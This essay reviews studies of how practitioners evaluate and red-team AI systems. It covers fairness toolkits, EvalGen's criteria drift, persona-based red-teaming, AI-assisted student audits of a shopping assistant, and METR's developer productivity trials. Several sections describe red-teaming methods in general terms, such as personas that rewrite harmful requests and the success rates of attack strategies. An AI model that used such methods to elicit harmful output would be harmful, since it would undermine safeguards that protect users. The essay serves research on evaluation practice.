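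The fairness toolkit study aimed to recruit people who had run into fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Forty-one volunteered, 23 answered the follow-up email, 14 booked a session, 12 turned up and 11 finished. Participation took up to two hours and earned a $50 gift card, so the 11 may have been more interested in fairness, or less busy, than the 30 who dropped out.

Before the session, each practitioner worked alone and unobserved in an online notebook with data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. They had to build a model that predicted how well students would do, so that teachers could decide who needed tutoring. They reported that this took 30 to 60 minutes.

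The hour-long session began with five to ten minutes of questions about that work. The practitioners then explored both toolkits for about half an hour, picked one and tried to use it in their notebook. They thought aloud, but the researchers also asked whether they could imagine using the toolkits at work and what would get in the way, and encouraged them to discuss how their understanding of the task was developing. Much of the talk was therefore Level 3 verbalization, or speech that answers a request.

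### The evidence for each misuse

Nine of the 11 practitioners assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring such features. This often fails because the model can pick up the same information from other features, known as proxies. According to Deng and colleagues, none of the seven considered proxies.

Much of this decision seems attributable to the preparatory task. A notebook can show that a participant deleted a column, but evidence of what they considered at the time comes mainly from a few minutes of answers afterwards. The participants' silence about proxies is weak evidence that none of them thought of proxies, although someone who had would presumably have been less content with deleting the column.

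The evidence is better for a second misuse. In the preparatory task, seven people had set up a regression problem, predicting a number such as a grade. Both toolkits offer more support for classification, where the model predicts a category such as "needs tutoring", and five of the seven switched to it when they discovered this. The notebook recorded the problem before the session and the video recorded it afterwards, so this finding doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

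The evidence for why practitioners made the switch comes from what they said. One said it made Fairlearn's example easier to follow. Without such remarks, the recordings would also be consistent with practitioners changing their minds about what the teachers needed. Only two people raised concerns about reformulating a problem to suit a toolkit.

An evaluator might similarly turn an open question about an agent's behaviour into a pass-or-fail test because the harness has a ready-made scorer for it. A researcher would miss this change unless they knew what the evaluator had planned before opening the harness. Leaving the preparatory task unobserved made it harder to study how people explored the data, but the task provided a baseline for detecting such changes.

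The third misuse was visible on the screen, where most practitioners copied code from tutorials or documentation straight into their notebooks. Several had said earlier that they would want advice from education or legal experts, but no expert was available in the session, so the copying doesn't show that they would skip that advice at work. Only one person tried to work out what a particular metric or choice of sensitive feature would imply, though this count again depends partly on what the others didn't say.

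The procedure may have encouraged some of this. People had to choose between two unfamiliar toolkits and produce something within the hour. At work, they could have looked for a third toolkit or come back the next day. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit may have led people to look for quick solutions. When asked, practitioners said they would do the same at work, where time is always short.

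The researchers also anonymously surveyed industry practitioners. Of the 24 who answered the relevant question, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution, which is also a report about habits.

Of the 71 people who started the survey, 56 completed at least one section and 21 finished it. The survey was better suited to questions about workplaces than to finding mistakes. For example, only five of 31 respondents said that their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness, which watching someone write code would not reveal. But people who think that deleting a column makes a model fair wouldn't report that belief as a mistake.

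### Building checks in EvalGen

EvalGen is for developers who have more model outputs than they can read. They want assertions, which are automatic checks that each output passes or fails. Some assertions are short programs, for example to count words, and others ask a language model to judge something like tone. Either kind can be wrong, which explains the title of the paper by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), *Who Validates the Validators?*

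In EvalGen, a language model suggests criteria in plain English, and the developer edits them. The model then writes several versions of an assertion for each criterion. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version that agrees best with those grades.

EvalGen measures how well its assertions agree with the developer's grades. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one assertion fails, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs they fail. The overall score is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate. In one of the researchers' own tests, the assertions caught 73% of bad product descriptions but also failed 39% of good ones, for a score of 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or about 0.66. Because the score depends on the developer's grades, it mixes two standards if the developer's idea of "good" changes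 halfway through grading.

The researchers recruited people to try EvalGen through a Twitter post addressed to anyone interested in the problem of who validates the validators. They took the first nine who had built products or company software with language models. Participants recruited this way probably already had doubts about automatic checks.

Each practitioner controlled a researcher's screen over Zoom. Shankar and colleagues supplied a default task because practitioners' own data might be confidential. The task was to check a model's attempts to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Practitioners worked for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then spent up to ten minutes answering questions and giving a rating. They worked in roughly the same way.

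| Step | What the practitioners did |
|---|---|
| Look over the outputs | Skimmed the table of 100 outputs |
| Open EvalGen | Six asked for suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded outputs first |
| Edit the criteria | Removed some suggestions and added one or two of their own |
| Grade outputs | Some stopped after ten, while others went on for up to ten minutes |
| Read the report | Spent a few minutes on how well the assertions matched their grades |
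| Check the other outputs | Ran the assertions on all 100 outputs and looked through the results |
| Revise | Three reopened EvalGen to change their criteria and assertions |

These recorded actions are the most solid part of the study. When reviewing the final results, eight of the nine practitioners mostly checked each assertion by looking at the outputs it had failed. This reveals false alarms, but not bad outputs that passed every assertion. Only one person went through the outputs row by row. An evaluator who opens only the agent transcripts that a scanner has flagged will likewise miss any bad transcripts it didn't flag.

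When asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the assertions had matched their grades, the nine practitioners gave mixed ratings of 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria, which they heard in remarks such as "I guess" during grading. But three of the five people they name as sounding uncertain gave a rating of 5, above the median of 4.

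The ratings may also reflect cases where the model's assertions didn't check what the practitioners meant. Everyone wanted a rule against hashtags, for example, but one person wanted the output to leave out Nike if the tweet said "#Nike", while another just wanted it to drop the # symbol. Both got the same assertion, which checked for the symbol. It matched the second person's grades but not the first's, and more grading couldn't have fixed the mismatch because all the candidate assertions had the same fault.

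### Standards that changed during grading

The study is best known for what Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People needed criteria to grade outputs, but the grading led them to change those criteria. The researchers observed two forms of drift and list the same five people for both.

In the first form, people saw a new kind of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it. EvalGen didn't let them go back and add one until they had finished the current round, so the evidence is mostly what they said they wanted.

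In the second, people kept a criterion but changed what it meant. Two practitioners wanted the model to pick out only proper nouns, and at first they marked an output as bad if it contained a single exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. EvalGen recorded their grades, but the old and new rules come from what they said. Without their comments, the shift from strict to lenient grades could equally be explained by fatigue.

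Several people also went back and changed earlier grades, which is a recorded action, though the paper doesn't say how many grades they changed. Another practitioner said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades. In a log, this person would look like a consistent grader. The remarks are a good argument for thinking aloud, because nothing else in the session would have shown that the person's grade differed from their judgment.

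Evaluators who count behaviors in agent transcripts are likely to face the same problem. Someone counting refusals might begin with explicit statements such as "I won't do this". Then they come across a model like the UK AI Security Institute's B4, which submitted apologies instead of flags, and have to decide whether an apology counts as a refusal. If they decide it does, the refusal rate for the transcripts they have already read may be too low.

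Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes a tool that more than 700 people in one organisation used to define criteria. Some fitted their criteria too closely to a single example, and others left them so vague that the grading model had to interpret the key concepts. An evaluator who rewrites the definition of a refusal after seeing B4 could fit it too closely to that one example.

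*Evalet* (2025) shows one way to test whether revisions help. Participants revised criteria to correct known grading problems, and the researchers then applied the revised criteria to a separate set of outputs with the same problems. This let them measure how often the revisions corrected the grades, rather than rely on how confident participants felt.

### Whether the procedure caused the drift

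There is good reason to suspect that the EvalGen sessions produced some of the drift. The practitioners were thinking aloud, and EvalGen prompted some of them to say why an output was bad. Such Level 3 requests tend to change performance, usually for the better. Someone who has to give a reason for a bad grade may form a criterion they wouldn't otherwise have, then apply it to the next output.

Being prompted for reasons is unlikely, on its own, to explain the drift. The paper describes only two people as receiving this prompt, the two who chose to grade outputs before selecting criteria, and only one of them is among the five whose criteria drifted. The other four had started from suggested or written criteria, and the paper describes their grading screen simply as having buttons for good and bad. A later passage mentions written feedback on bad grades in connection with other participants,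 so others may also have given reasons.

Similar changes happen outside EvalGen. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) described "concept evolution", in which people who label data for machine learning change their idea of the category as they go. In five experiments, including a controlled lab study, a tool for organising labels helped people label more consistently. Consistency can be measured from the labels themselves, so this evidence doesn't rest only on what people say. Shankar and colleagues also point to teachers, who often update a grading rubric as they see common errors in students' work, and teachers don't normally talk to a researcher while marking essays.

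Thinking aloud by itself doesn't always lead people to keep revising their criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with overlapping authors and a similar method. In the first, 12 practitioners thought aloud for 25 minutes while trying to improve a language model's scoring of material such as essays or job applications. They discovered their criteria gradually, much as in EvalGen, and one wondered aloud whether the criteria would ever be exhaustive.

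The researchers then built Attune, a tool that compares records with one another and derives criteria from them. Eight experts from fields such as medicine, law and education used it for 35 to 40 minutes and were again encouraged to think aloud. They added or deleted a few criteria early on and then rarely went back to them.

Perhaps people's criteria change less when the tool has already based them on the data. But the experts each scored only three to eight records themselves, so they had fewer opportunities to change their minds than the EvalGen practitioners, some of whom graded for ten minutes. Attune also made some changes awkward. Several experts wanted to edit a criterion's definition but could only delete the criterion and add a new one. The experts may also have trusted the list too quickly, a risk that Chopra and colleagues acknowledge.

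In a larger study than these, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and maths teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for a model's answers before seeing any. Participants then looked at three answers and were asked to refine their criteria or add new ones. The researchers report that their results confirm criteria drift, but this request almost guaranteed some change. Five language models given the same instruction also produced criteria based on features of the answers they were shown. The results can show what kinds of criteria people add when asked, but not how often they would change their criteria unprompted.

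A changed grade also doesn't prove that someone's standards have changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) surveyed 63 researchers at Duke University, who rated the same research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart, without knowing that it would return. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the average rating hardly moved, and the researchers gave about the same weight as before to qualities such as originality and feasibility. So people's grades can change even when nobody asks them to talk and their priorities stay the same.

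A researcher can't tell from grades alone whether an evaluator has adopted a new standard or is just being inconsistent. The evaluator's spoken reasoning could show which, but thinking aloud may itself have caused the change. Shankar and colleagues had no silent group, so they can't say how much drift would have occurred without talking. The evidence from labelling and teaching makes it likely that drift is real, but we can't infer much about evaluators with an established rubric from its frequency among nine people new to the task.

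Forty minutes was also too short to show whether criteria eventually settle. The researchers doubt it, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep testing what a standard means.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, followed a team building an educational chatbot. The developers showed experts the chatbot's answers next to a language model's ratings and asked whether the criteria captured meaningful qualities. The experts found disagreements between their own judgments and the model's, and could edit the draft criteria in a shared document. In a team like this, questions about the criteria are part of the job, so drift that results from them isn't an artefact of research, as it would be for an evaluator who normally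 grades alone.

### What interviews found, and what they missed

Neither the toolkit sessions nor the EvalGen sessions followed an evaluation to the point where someone had to act on it. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models about how they evaluate them. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and took place between February and May 2025. Seventeen participants said they had evaluation results but couldn't turn them into improvements.

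Results were sometimes too vague to act on. One team accepted a tester's comment that its chatbot seemed patronising, but couldn't tell from the remark whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona or the length of its answers. Exact results could also be unhelpful, because a low score might come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the search system that finds documents for it, or a combination of these. The evaluator with a score of zero has the same problem when they can't tell whether the agent or the sandbox is at fault.

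An hour with EvalGen could hardly have revealed this, because the practitioners could stop once they had a set of assertions they liked, and nobody had to repair a product with the results. The interviews also covered meetings and office politics. Thirteen people described trying to get colleagues to agree on what they were evaluating, and ten described having to argue for evaluation to happen at all.

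At one company, designers and product managers meant something different by "quality" than the AI engineers did. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents support an answer, partly because it was the option people rejected least. A recording of an engineer grading answers for groundedness would show careful work, but not that the team had chosen the criterion as a compromise. An interviewee from the company had also asked whether it would withdraw the product if scores were bad, and nobody answered.

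Interviews are much worse than observation at capturing what people do at the keyboard. Twelve of the 19 interviewees said they began with "vibe checks", informal trials to see whether a system's output felt right. One called these checks irreplaceable, yet only three of the 12 could explain with any clarity what they did. An observer could at least have recorded which prompts they tried and when they stopped. People in the EvalGen sessions likewise began by skimming the outputs, and the researchers could watch them.

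People also can't report mistakes they don't know they are making. None of the practitioners who deleted a column to make a model fair would have listed that among their difficulties, and the person who gave grades they didn't believe in might well have described their grading as consistent. Van der Maden and colleagues note that they recorded what people say they do, and that watching people work might reveal something different, especially for vibe checks.

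Interviews and think-aloud sessions can give different results even for the same person. The fairness practitioners, for example, said they would want expert advice and then copied a tutorial. Neither result clearly shows how they work. Their interview answers may describe what they intend to do, and they may have lacked the time and colleagues to do it during the session.

The diary study in *Lexara* (2026) avoids some of these limits because participants did real work and reported on it within a day rather than months later. Six people at a large technology company spent two weeks using an evaluation toolkit on their own data and prompts to test systems that answer questions by making charts. Each day they filled in a structured log of what they had tested, which model and prompt they had chosen and why, what they observed, and how confident they were.

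But a log with a field for reasons requires people to explain their choices every day, which is a Level 3 request, and by the second week they may have been choosing tests that were easy to write up. The log also contains only what they thought worth entering, so an evaluator could leave out eight of ten failed attempts and still fill it in honestly.

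## Red-teamers thinking aloud: two studies from 2026

The practitioners in the toolkit and EvalGen sessions worked with school records and tweets. Red-teamers have a less comfortable job. They invent requests that a model should refuse, often by imagining the kind of person who would make them, and in a think-aloud session they do this while a researcher listens. In two studies from 2026, run by overlapping research teams, professional AI evaluators thought aloud while attacking an AI system. Both studies also recorded what participants did in the software, so what they said can be compared with what they did.

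### Writing as oneself and writing as a character

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 11 people in industry who evaluate and red-team generative AI. (Deng also led the fairness toolkit study.) The participants tried a tool in which the red-teamer describes a persona and a language model rewrites a harmful starting request as that person might put it. The red-teamer can then edit the result, ask for suggestions or go back and change the persona.

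The researchers encouraged participants to think aloud through three sessions. In the first, participants spent about ten minutes reworking three starting prompts by hand to get unsafe or biased output from a model. In the second, also about ten minutes, they could choose from ready-made lists of risks and attack styles. In the third, they used the persona tool for about 30 minutes, and a ten-minute exit interview followed. Everyone did the sessions in this order, so some of their fluency with personas may have come from practice in the first two.

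Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona about themselves, mostly describing their hobbies and background. They tended to give other personas useful skills, such as a spy's languages or a talent for manipulation. Deng and colleagues report that people writing in the first person were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content than those writing about a character. Participant P03 said that writing "I" "felt too close and I kept pulling back". The only participant who never wrote as themselves said they preferred a fictional character.

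This result deserves attention from anyone planning to record red-teamers, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper doesn't report how many people held back, and participants chose whether to write as "I". The personas also differed in more than the pronoun. A prompt written for a spy is likely to be more aggressive than one written for a developer who likes rock climbing, however the person writing it feels.

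The paper's automated tests support this doubt. A language model did all the rewriting in these tests, so human reluctance could not affect the prompts. Two expert personas, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, raised the average share of successful attacks from 15% to about 21% and 26%. With two ordinary personas, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, the share was 14% and 13%. The best evidence that people held back for personal reasons is therefore what they said. P03's remark compares two experiences in hindsight, so it is closer to an explanation than to a thought reported as it occurred.

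The record of actions doesn't settle the question. P03 wrote the most personas but made only three further edits to the resulting prompts. One passage of the paper says P03 had no successful attacks, while another describes a successful one. Across the group, the number of successes correlated positively with the number of edits (0.79) and negatively with the number of personas written (−0.68). Someone who keeps pulling back might well start a new persona instead of pushing an existing prompt further. But people may also keep editing prompts that are nearly working. Deng and colleagues treat these correlations as hypotheses for a larger study.

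Speech was more clearly useful for explaining small decisions. For example, P06 revised a persona after reading a suggestion from the tool about an interest in technology, and explained that it had prompted them to add how they used ChatGPT. A log would show only that the persona had changed. Other participants took an idea from a suggestion without following it, and a count of accepted suggestions would miss this influence.

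### Whether an observer makes red-teamers hold back

Someone who hesitates to type "I" might also hesitate to say it, because people who think aloud mostly speak as themselves, and a listener hears the idea before the speaker has decided whether to use it. This is only a hypothesis. Neither 2026 study compared red-teamers who talked with those who worked in silence, and there appears to be no such comparison elsewhere.

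If the hypothesis is right, it could cause two problems. A red-teamer might type a harmful prompt without voicing the thinking behind it. This would leave a gap in the verbal protocol, but the researcher could see from the typed prompt that something was missing. Or the red-teamer might drop the idea because someone is listening. This reactivity would be much harder to detect, because neither the recording nor the log would contain the attack. The team might then wrongly count the untried attack as one the model had withstood.

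Indirect evidence suggests that red-teamers care how they sound. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, some for work and some for fun. One participant talked about subjugating AI systems and later asked the researchers not to "put my name on that data point". Someone who had the same second thoughts before speaking would leave the remark out, and the researchers would not know. Inie and colleagues also thought it unlikely that people would tell them about illegal activity.

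Who is listening may also matter. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, quote a woman who red-teams for a technology company in China. She felt slightly uncomfortable when a male colleague presented work on detecting pornography, and said the atmosphere was much more normal when a woman presented it. This is one person's account, but the people in the room handled such material as part of their jobs.

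On the other hand, red-teamers discuss harmful content with colleagues all the time, and a research session may give them permission to go further. P03 said that writing about a character felt "more like an experiment", and the session itself was an experiment. An audience could also make some people bolder. Inie and colleagues recruited first among those most active in online discussions and demonstrations of such attacks, who were evidently comfortable being watched. So an observer could make red-teamers hold back or go further, and a group average might hide both effects.

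Keeping a distance from harmful material may also protect red-teamers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares them with content moderators, who cope partly by balancing emotional sensitivity with desensitisation. Having to voice every harmful idea might upset that balance. Deng and colleagues told participants that they could pause or stop at any time, and suggest that future tools let red-teamers switch between first and third person. The moderator of a think-aloud session could likewise let participants say "the attacker would" instead of "I would". But the researchers warn that writing as a character may produce prompts that are less like those of real users, so this approach could also change how participants red-team.

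To test the hypothesis, researchers could randomly assign red-teamers to work in silence, think aloud alone with a recorder running, or think aloud to a researcher. They would also have to keep constant whether people wrote as themselves or as a character. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in could then judge how far the typed prompts went. If people who talked alone went as far as the silent group, while those with a listener stopped short, the listener would be the likely cause. But people who talk to a recorder know that someone will listen later. Finding enough participants would also be a problem, as Deng and colleagues describe recruiting even 11 experienced practitioners as extremely difficult.

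### What the logs of 71 students recorded

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger group because it recruited students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming. The study tested a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration. In class, 71 students tried to make a simulated shopping assistant fail. They worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the help first.

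Three AI agents provided the help. One proposed messages to send to the assistant, another flagged possible failures in its replies, and the third drafted a report. The students did not think aloud. The evidence comes from the software's logs and a written survey at the end.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages counted as successful attacks | 11 (4%) | 51 (16%) |
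| Messages rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Different attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

In sessions where the drafting agent was available, students submitted 150 of their 160 reports unedited from the agent's draft, so the greater length of these reports is not evidence that the students worked more thoroughly.

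This would have been hard to discover from speech alone. A student who submits a draft unread says nothing about it, and one who reads it carefully and agrees may also say nothing. Another might criticise the wording aloud and then submit it unchanged. A researcher with only the audio recordings could hear many thoughtful remarks about the reports without learning that hardly any had led to a change. Evaluators who let an AI agent summarise agent transcripts could give the same misleading impression.

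The log doesn't record why the students left the drafts alone. They had only 12 minutes, nothing depended on the reports, and some of the drafts may have been good. One student wrote in the survey that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The student was writing from memory, and a think-aloud session might have caught this lack of thought as it happened, or prevented it.

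Other entries in the log are harder to interpret. The flagging agent reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, and in 264 of those, the category in the student's record matched the agent's. These matches may overstate how often students agreed with the agent, because only 51 of the 310 messages counted as successful attacks. At least 213 messages therefore had the agent's category even though the attack was unsuccessful in the final record. Students could change the labels that came with the drafts, but some probably just left them in place. Others may have used the category for the failure they were aiming for. Hearing a few students think aloud as they filled in the form would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

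The success rate has a related weakness, because it depends on whether students thought their attacks had worked. A language model judged this from each student's written reflection and final report, and with AI help the final report was usually an AI draft. The average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with AI help, but some of that rise may reflect the agents' opinions rather than better attacks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have changed how students interpreted the assistant's replies, and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from. The average also doesn't show that 35 of the 71 students had no success in either condition.

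In the survey, twenty-four students said the suggested messages helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, and ten said their own messages were more creative or effective. In the log, suggested messages succeeded 19.1% of the time and students' own messages 12.9% in the same condition. That difference could be due to chance, so the log neither supports nor disproves the ten students' view.

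Six students said the suggestions had also narrowed their thinking. One noticed that after using a few, they began writing their own prompts in a similar style. Someone thinking aloud might not mention such a gradual change, because they may never decide to imitate anything. A researcher could look for it in the log by comparing the wording of the prompts each student wrote before and after seeing suggestions.

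### What practitioners wanted before acting on a finding

Park and colleagues then showed the students' records to four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. Their jobs included managing red-teaming, testing systems before release and classifying the severity of failures. Each had a session of about 60 minutes that combined thinking aloud with an interview. They described their current work, tried one or two attacks, read a few of the students' records and then explored a dashboard that summarised all the records.

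Before the practitioners saw the dashboard, the moderator asked them to list the questions they wanted it to answer. At the end, they said which ones it had answered. Listing the questions beforehand was sensible, because people who see a chart first tend to ask about what is on it. But the moderator also asked questions throughout, so much of what the practitioners said was Level 3 speech.

The four red-teamers opened the dashboard with different priorities. One went first to the category with the most failures. Another looked for privacy, fairness and policy problems, which her team would escalate even if they were rare. A third put severity ahead of frequency. The fourth wanted to know who had taken part and what the label "safety" covered.

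The practitioner who started with the largest category immediately asked whether the failures came from the model or from the lack of a moderation layer (the filters a company places around a model). The evaluator who sees a score of zero faces the same kind of question.

Before acting on a finding, the practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered and how it had produced the result. They also wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix to see whether it still worked. They had doubts about the AI agents that had helped with the audit. They asked when someone had last updated the attack strategies, and one worried that the generated messages would all be similar. Another said of red-teaming staff, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

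These people said what they would need, but nobody in the sessions had to approve a fix or delay a release. All four also came from one platform, and another company might act on less. Still, they had good reason to ask how a finding came about, given the 150 unedited drafts. A practitioner can't tell from a polished report whether the student agreed with it or never read it. Park and colleagues recommend that audit records show which parts an agent generated and what the person accepted or changed.

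### What interviews with red-teamers cover

Interviews have revealed much more about red-teamers' workplaces than either of these studies has. Ren and colleagues asked 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it about their typical day, their strategies, their reactions to harmful content and the support they received. One said managers who wanted the defenders to win had ordered the team to stop an attack. Another worked from a fixed list of keywords, and the team's discussions didn't go beyond it.

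In the main round of 15 interviews, 11 people also had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but avoided the ones available. The researchers didn't watch anyone work. When a participant says they simulate attacks and then write a report, we don't learn why they might abandon one line of attack after three messages and persist with another for twenty.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* has the same gap, although its 22 interviews went into more detail about one kind of decision, how to choose and build datasets. Twenty participants treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and two treated it as detecting inappropriate content. These views affected what they measured. The first group cared about how much of the space they had covered, and the second about agreement with labels assigned in advance. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, so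 the balance may differ in company teams.

To discourage idealised accounts, the interviewers read each participant's published work beforehand and based their questions on it. A published dataset can remind someone of what they built, much as a replay does, but it leaves out the prompts they discarded. The researchers argue that observation can uncover tacit work that interviews miss, but reveals less about why people make their choices. Thinking aloud should in principle capture some of both, at least for reasons that come to mind during the work.

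Inie and colleagues had already tried something like this in December 2022 and January 2023. After their first interview, they found that concrete examples made the conversation much more productive, so they began asking people to share their screens and attack a model live. They describe this as a think-aloud method for uncovering tacit knowledge. From 1,603 minutes of video they built a catalogue of 12 strategies and 35 techniques. For most of their findings, they deliberately didn't count how many people did what. The catalogue shows the range of what red-teamers do, but not how someone moves from one technique to the next.

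### The wording of the task

A red-teamer in a think-aloud study receives two sets of instructions, one about talking and one about what to attack. Researchers have tested instructions about talking for decades. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined instructions about what to attack in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, how specifically they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm.

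They then took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers and had a language model adapt them to different risks, which produced 45 versions. Another run of the same model used each version to generate 100 attacks, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models, making 22,500 attempts in total. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones.

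No humans took part in these simulations, and Feffer and colleagues say the simulations cannot replace studies with human participants. The effects of examples and definitions are also uncertain because their presence varied only between the five original sets, which differed in other ways too. The researchers suggest that definitions may have triggered refusals by spelling out the harm. A target model could refuse a person's prompts for the same reason, but a human red-teamer might read a definition differently, for example as a limit on what to try.

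Still, the wording could easily affect people too. If one group of red-teamers gets worked examples and another gets a definition of harm, a difference in what they say aloud may come from the briefing rather than from how they think. Researchers should give everyone the same task instructions and publish them alongside the instructions for thinking aloud.

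## Work that lasts hours: METR's recordings, self-reports and agent logs

Most of the sessions described so far lasted about an hour, but evaluators can spend days on one set of agent transcripts. METR has studied people doing longer technical work. Its participants mostly wrote software and did not think aloud, but METR could compare their beliefs about their work with records of it, which think-aloud researchers can rarely do.

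### 16 developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

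The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They usually recorded their screens, and they noted how long each task took. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
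| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' belief, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The slowdown applies to the models of early 2025 and to developers who knew their code extremely well, and METR thinks AI has helped developers more since then. The relevant finding here is the gap of 39 percentage points between what developers believed afterwards and what the researchers measured. The measurement was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but even if the true figure was 2%, the developers' average belief was wrong by more than 20 points.

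The measured slowdown is itself based on self-reports, because developers noted how long each task took. Becker and colleagues checked these times against the length of the screen recordings. For the tasks they compared, the recordings implied a slowdown of 25% and the developers' notes implied 24%. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy if the researchers had already dropped tasks where the two times differed by more than 20%, as they did when analysing how developers spent their time. The developers seem to have been about right on how long particular tasks took, even though they misjudged how AI affected their speed overall.

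### A question that memory can't answer

In the exit survey, METR asked developers how much AI had changed the time they needed for all their tasks. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast, and 0.5 meant half as fast. METR also interviewed them between one day and about six weeks after their last task, and the interview outline included a similar question.

Nobody could answer this question from memory alone, because it is general (it covers every task) and counterfactual (it requires comparing each task with a version the developer never did). Ericsson and Simon's model implies that people will work out an answer to such a question from whatever they believe. The women who rated the job applicant were in the same position, since each had read only one version of the application.

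The developers had more evidence than those women. Each had done about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and could have averaged the times in their notes. They probably didn't, since their beliefs barely changed over the trial. The experts, who had done none of the tasks, also expected AI to save time. Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern when participants and outsiders relied on the same theory.

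The model explains why the answer was a guess, but not why the guess was too optimistic. Perhaps work that takes less effort feels faster. One developer said that tasks done with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference.

The developers had some idea of where AI would help more, though they were wrong about whether it helped on average. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, and it slowed them down most where they had forecast the smallest.

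A developer who overestimates what AI does for him in general can still report a particular event accurately. One developer said he had "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve one problem with AI before deleting the result and writing the code himself, which a recording could confirm. The trial therefore doesn't discredit cued retrospective reports, but it doesn't show that they are accurate either, because METR's interview outline had developers go through their task data, not their recordings.

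Without a cue, people can forget even simple facts about how they worked. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant looks back on the trial after several newer models had come out and writes, "I'm trying to recall if I was even using agents at the start." Their screen recordings would probably have shown whether they were.

### What the recordings showed

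METR paid people to label 128 of the recordings, or 143 hours of video, with categories such as writing code or waiting for an AI. The labels were precise to about ten seconds. After dropping recordings with faults or large timing discrepancies, the researchers analysed 84 hours. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

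Such figures help researchers judge how representative individual remarks are. One developer said he spent the waiting time on Twitter, and another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. Both may be right about themselves, but a researcher who heard only the first would overestimate the problem of waiting.

The labellers also had a category for thinking, which they used when someone was at the computer and appeared to be working out what to do next. They could time these pauses but couldn't tell what the person was thinking about. Similarly, 75% of developers said they typically read every line of AI-written code they used, but a recording can show only that the code was on the screen long enough to read.

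Labelling was slow, so METR began with the shorter recordings. This left the long tasks, which are the most like a day of reading logs, underrepresented. Although nobody had to think aloud, several developers said that being in the trial sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trusted its data. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Cutting pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

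Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they weren't submitting certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

In the data that remained, AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those AI helps most.

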